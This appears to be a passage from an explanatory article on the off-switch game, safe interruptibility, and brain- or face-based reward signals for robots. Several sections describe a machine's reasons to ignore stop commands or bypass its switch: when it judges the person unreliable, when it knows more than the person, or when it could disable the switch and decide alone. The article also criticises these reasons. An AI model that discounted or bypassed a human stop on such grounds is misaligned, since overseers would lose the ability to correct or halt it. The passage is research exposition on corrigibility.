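Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U. A person who always decides correctly allows every good action and blocks every harmful one. Waiting for that decision then avoids all the harm that acting could cause and keeps all the benefit that switching off would lose. The value of waiting is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being harmful, even if the probability of harm is very small.

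The argument depends on a link between the person's decision and U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never be better than the robot's best alternative. If the robot were certain of U, it would have nothing to learn from the person, so any chance of a human mistake would make waiting worse.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting pays 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. Waiting for someone who is always right pays 0.9, so the value of waiting is 0.5. Now let f be the chance that a good action is stopped (a false stop) and m the chance that a harmful one goes ahead (a missed stop):

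payoff from waiting = 0.9 × (1 − f) − 0.5 × m

If the two error rates are equal, waiting is worse than acting once they exceed about 36%. If no stops are missed, waiting remains worthwhile until the rate of false stops exceeds about 56%. Missed stops alone can never make waiting worse than acting, because they only let through actions the robot would have taken without waiting. Missed stops are usually more dangerous for people, but false stops give this kind of machine a reason to bypass its switch.

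*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the same calculation works for any beliefs about U and any pattern of human error. It requires only the probability that the action is good, the average gain and loss, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case. The source of an error doesn't affect the payoff, so the formula can also cover decoding errors. The table applies it to error rates from earlier experiments. Acting without waiting would give a payoff of 0.40.

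| Source of the decision | False stops | Missed stops | Payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who is always right, using a perfect signal | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Muscle gesture, with ten seconds to respond | 0.9% | 15% | 0.82 |
| Error-related potentials, as decoded by Lopes-Dias and colleagues | 13.2% | 30% | 0.63 |
| Testers approving a coding agent's commands, if they refuse 3% of safe ones | 3% | 86.4% | 0.44 |
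| EEG decoder in the robot supervision experiment, if its 54% accuracy applies to both kinds of trial | 46% | 46% | 0.26 |

The rows for bodily signals assume that the person judges every action correctly. Even so, quite a poor signal can apparently be worth waiting for when one action in ten is harmful.

When a machine is more confident that its action is safe, the human signal must have far fewer errors for waiting to be worthwhile. If the chance of harm were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, waiting would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 0.5% of good actions were stopped, so the muscle gesture's 0.9% would be too high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can already choose the right action and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so an off switch within the toddler's reach would do more harm than good.

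They also derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

value of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s measures how steeply, on average, the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more if the robot is uncertain and the person is more likely to allow actions of higher value. But in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified were less useful, so designers cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible.

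### Should a machine override a mistaken stop?

The calculation also determines whether the robot should obey a stop it has already received. In the example, ignoring the stop has a positive expected value if 0.9 × f exceeds 0.5 × (1 − m), which is exactly when waiting is worse than acting. A machine that only maximises expected value would therefore ignore stops from anyone it estimated to be unreliable enough.

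Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that robots should sometimes be allowed to disobey orders. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but not let a child switch it to manual by accident. In their model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot uses them to estimate what the person wants. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model that acts on its best estimate does better on average than one that follows every order. In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

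But the robot's model of what the person wants may be wrong. Milli and colleagues found that a robot disobeyed too often when its model left out something the person cared about, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A delivery robot whose model did not include wet floors, for example, might treat an order to stop in front of a puddle as a mistake. Including irrelevant features did much less damage, because it made the robot more obedient. The researchers also tested a robot that obeyed its first ten orders, then checked how well its model fitted them and went on obeying if the fit was poor. This improved results when features were missing, though the check relies on a particular method of estimating preferences. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

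A more basic objection is that a stop gives little protection if the machine can discount it. People need the stop most when the machine's model is wrong, but the machine uses that same model to decide whether the stop was a mistake. Suppose the machine estimates the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 10. With the muscle gesture's error rates, it would ignore every stop, and its average payoff would fall from 0.82 to 0.40.

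Obeying a false stop usually does little harm. The case of the child in the car is better handled by deciding in advance who may give the command. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly limits the duty to accept shutdown requests to specified circumstances, since different situations may call for different behaviour. In those circumstances, a hard-wired stop can take effect before the system works out what the command meant.

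Other researchers try to build machines that accept being stopped even if they are certain of their goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert a goal into one that lets people shut the system down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate goals is enough to guarantee that people can do so in a version of the off-switch game. These are mathematical results, so a trained system would still have to acquire the goals they describe.

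### When the machine knows more than the person

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that the robot can have a reason to bypass the person even if they never make a mistake given the information they have.

In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a utility of 0.

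| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person cannot tell which type of code it has. Their best option is to let the code run on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern, which raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

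Giving the person more information can raise the average payoff but reduce the person's control. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waited for the person when the person could see only the first digit of the version number. When the person could see the full number, the best strategy was for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rose from 1 to 1.33.

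A full explanation solves the problem in the first example. If the assistant could tell the person which type of code it had, the person would allow only the two combinations that work, and the expected value of waiting would be (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. This also supports using approval prompts that describe what an action will do. But the explanation must be complete, because Garber and colleagues prove that a slightly larger but still limited set of messages can make the assistant wait less.

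Their model also assumes that asking the person has no downside. In the earlier example, waiting for a perfect decision gains 0.5, so it would not be worthwhile if each interruption lowered the payoff by more than that. The model also covers only one decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions in which the AI learns when to ask and when to act alone. Over several steps, a machine may also have other ways to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions for obedience: the machine's uncertainty is well calibrated, the person's decisions are rational enough to be informative, and the machine has no other way to learn what the person wants.

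### How interruptions bias learning

A system can also learn something unintended from being stopped, even if it doesn't reason about anyone's wishes. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that learns by reinforcement, trying actions and coming to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If interrupted trips earn nothing, trips outside earn 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though nobody wanted to discourage it from fetching boxes.

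False triggers could have the same effect. If a jaw sensor often registered chewing as a stop command, a household robot might learn to avoid the dining room at mealtimes.

Whether this happens depends partly on the learning algorithm. Two common ones, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the long-term value of each action, and after every step they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

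Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If a person interrupts the robot, the interruption determines its next action. Sarsa includes the low value of that action in its estimate for going outside. Q-learning instead uses the value of the best action the robot could have taken, so the interruption leaves no lasting bias. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa are safely interruptible in this sense.

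The proof requires the system to sometimes ignore the button during training, because if interruptions always succeeded, the robot might never explore some situations enough to learn their value. The probability that an interruption takes effect must approach 100% over time. One schedule that meets these requirements sets it at 1 − c ÷ log(t) after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this share, and a designer could confine such training to a simulator, but a real emergency stop should never be designed to ignore interruptions.

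Orseau and Armstrong want the machine to learn nothing from an interruption, whereas the off-switch game depends on the machine learning from it. Each approach suits a different kind of stop. A stop because of rain gives a robot no evidence about whether fetching boxes is useful, but the robot should learn from a stop just before it hits someone. The signal is the same in both cases, so the system has to find out the reason some other way. One solution is to carry out every stop without learning from it, and then ask the person whether the robot had done something wrong.

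### Brain and facial signals as reward

Explicit feedback takes effort, so researchers have tried using spontaneous reactions as the reward. Most experiments use error-related potentials, which a decoder detects in the EEG after each robot action.

In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015), 12 people watched a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one. Only the participants knew which target the device was supposed to reach. The device began by moving at random, and whenever the decoder detected an error response, the learning algorithm made that move less likely. Training the decoder took about 25 minutes per person for each device. Its average accuracy was only 72.5% to 74.3%, yet the devices reached over 12 targets per 100 moves, compared with about 2.3 for random movement. The decoder also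 worked for targets that were not in its training data, and its accuracy changed little as the devices made fewer errors.

In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), a robot had to learn what a person's hand gestures meant, with the person's brain signals as its only reward. Seven people taught a simulated robot and seven taught a real one. The decoder detected error responses with a balanced accuracy of 91% for the simulated robot and 90% for the real one. The real robot learned which of three movements to make for each gesture, even though people chose the gestures freely.

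These tasks had few possible actions and obvious mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) tested a harder task, in which a simulated arm had to move a can past several obstacles. Besides a reward for success and a penalty for collisions, the arm received a continuous reward of 1 minus the decoder's estimated probability that a person's brain signals showed an error response. For most people, the decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signals, in none without them, and in 54% with a detailed hand-designed reward, though results varied widely between runs.

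However, the software replayed EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot, not this arm. The experiment is good evidence that learning can tolerate decoding errors, but it does not show that people would notice the mistakes that matter in this task.

Averages can also leave out people for whom the method fails. The review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes an online study with seven participants that reported results for only five, because decoding for the other two was too inaccurate to guide learning.

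#### Predicting the brain's response

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, used human brain responses to train a self-driving system without recording anyone's brain during the training. They first recorded EEG from people in a driving simulator as the car in front braked unexpectedly, and used data from 20 of the 32 people they recruited. A neural network then learned to predict from images of the road whether a scene would evoke a strong brain response, and was right 82% of the time. The researchers used this prediction as a penalty when training the self-driving system, alongside fixed penalties for collisions and for standing still.

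In an emergency-braking test scored out of 100, the system averaged 79, compared with 16 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Another version, trained on about 10 hours of people choosing the better of two video clips, averaged 66. Each average comes from five training runs. The standard deviations for the two best methods were 31 to 39, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance, but the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning is more convincing.

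The brain response in this study reflects surprise and mental effort, so it does not necessarily mean the driver disapproved. It was also much stronger when participants had to brake themselves than when an AI system braked for them. Someone who only supervises a car may therefore produce a weaker signal. Zhuang and colleagues note that their predictor is specific to the situations they trained it on.

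#### Learning from faces

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed people watching an agent perform a task badly and trained a neural network to infer from their facial reactions which events were better or worse. The network's output could then improve the agent's behaviour as people watched live, and could also evaluate a robot arm's movements in a different task. This suggests that faces carry some usable information about how well a machine is doing.

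### Errors that more data cannot fix

A decoder that is right 73% of the time is too unreliable for an emergency stop, but it can still train a robot because learning combines many judgements. If errors are independent, a majority of five judgements is right about 87% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 99.3%. Random errors slow learning but don't change what the robot eventually learns.

Systematic errors do change what the robot learns. Suppose a harmless movement startles people every time the robot makes it. The same decoder would report an error 73% of the time. After 25 repetitions, the majority of its reports would be wrong with 99.3% probability, and more repetitions would raise that probability further.

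The bias does not have to be this extreme. For example, a robot might hand over tools slowly, dropping 10% of them, or quickly, dropping 5%. The decoder detects 70% of the drops. It also reports an error in 10% of successful slow handovers and, because speed surprises people, in 20% of successful quick ones.

| Method | Tools dropped | Handovers with a reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 16% |
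| Quick | 5% | 22.5% |

The robot would learn to use the slow method, which drops twice as many tools. People might want this if they dislike being startled more than picking up tools, but no one can tell from the signal whether they do.

Mistakes that people do not notice cause the opposite bias because they provoke no reaction. Garber and colleagues cite research showing that feedback from people who see only part of the situation can reward work that looks good but has hidden flaws. Habitual approvals would have a similar effect, so a coding agent trained on the clicks of Anthropic's testers would learn that dangerous commands are usually acceptable.

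A decoder's overall accuracy does not reveal these problems, so developers need to compare the signal with known outcomes separately for each kind of action, including harmless surprises and hard-to-see mistakes. Where the signal is consistently wrong, they can correct it with explicit feedback or a fixed penalty, as Zhuang and colleagues did for collisions.
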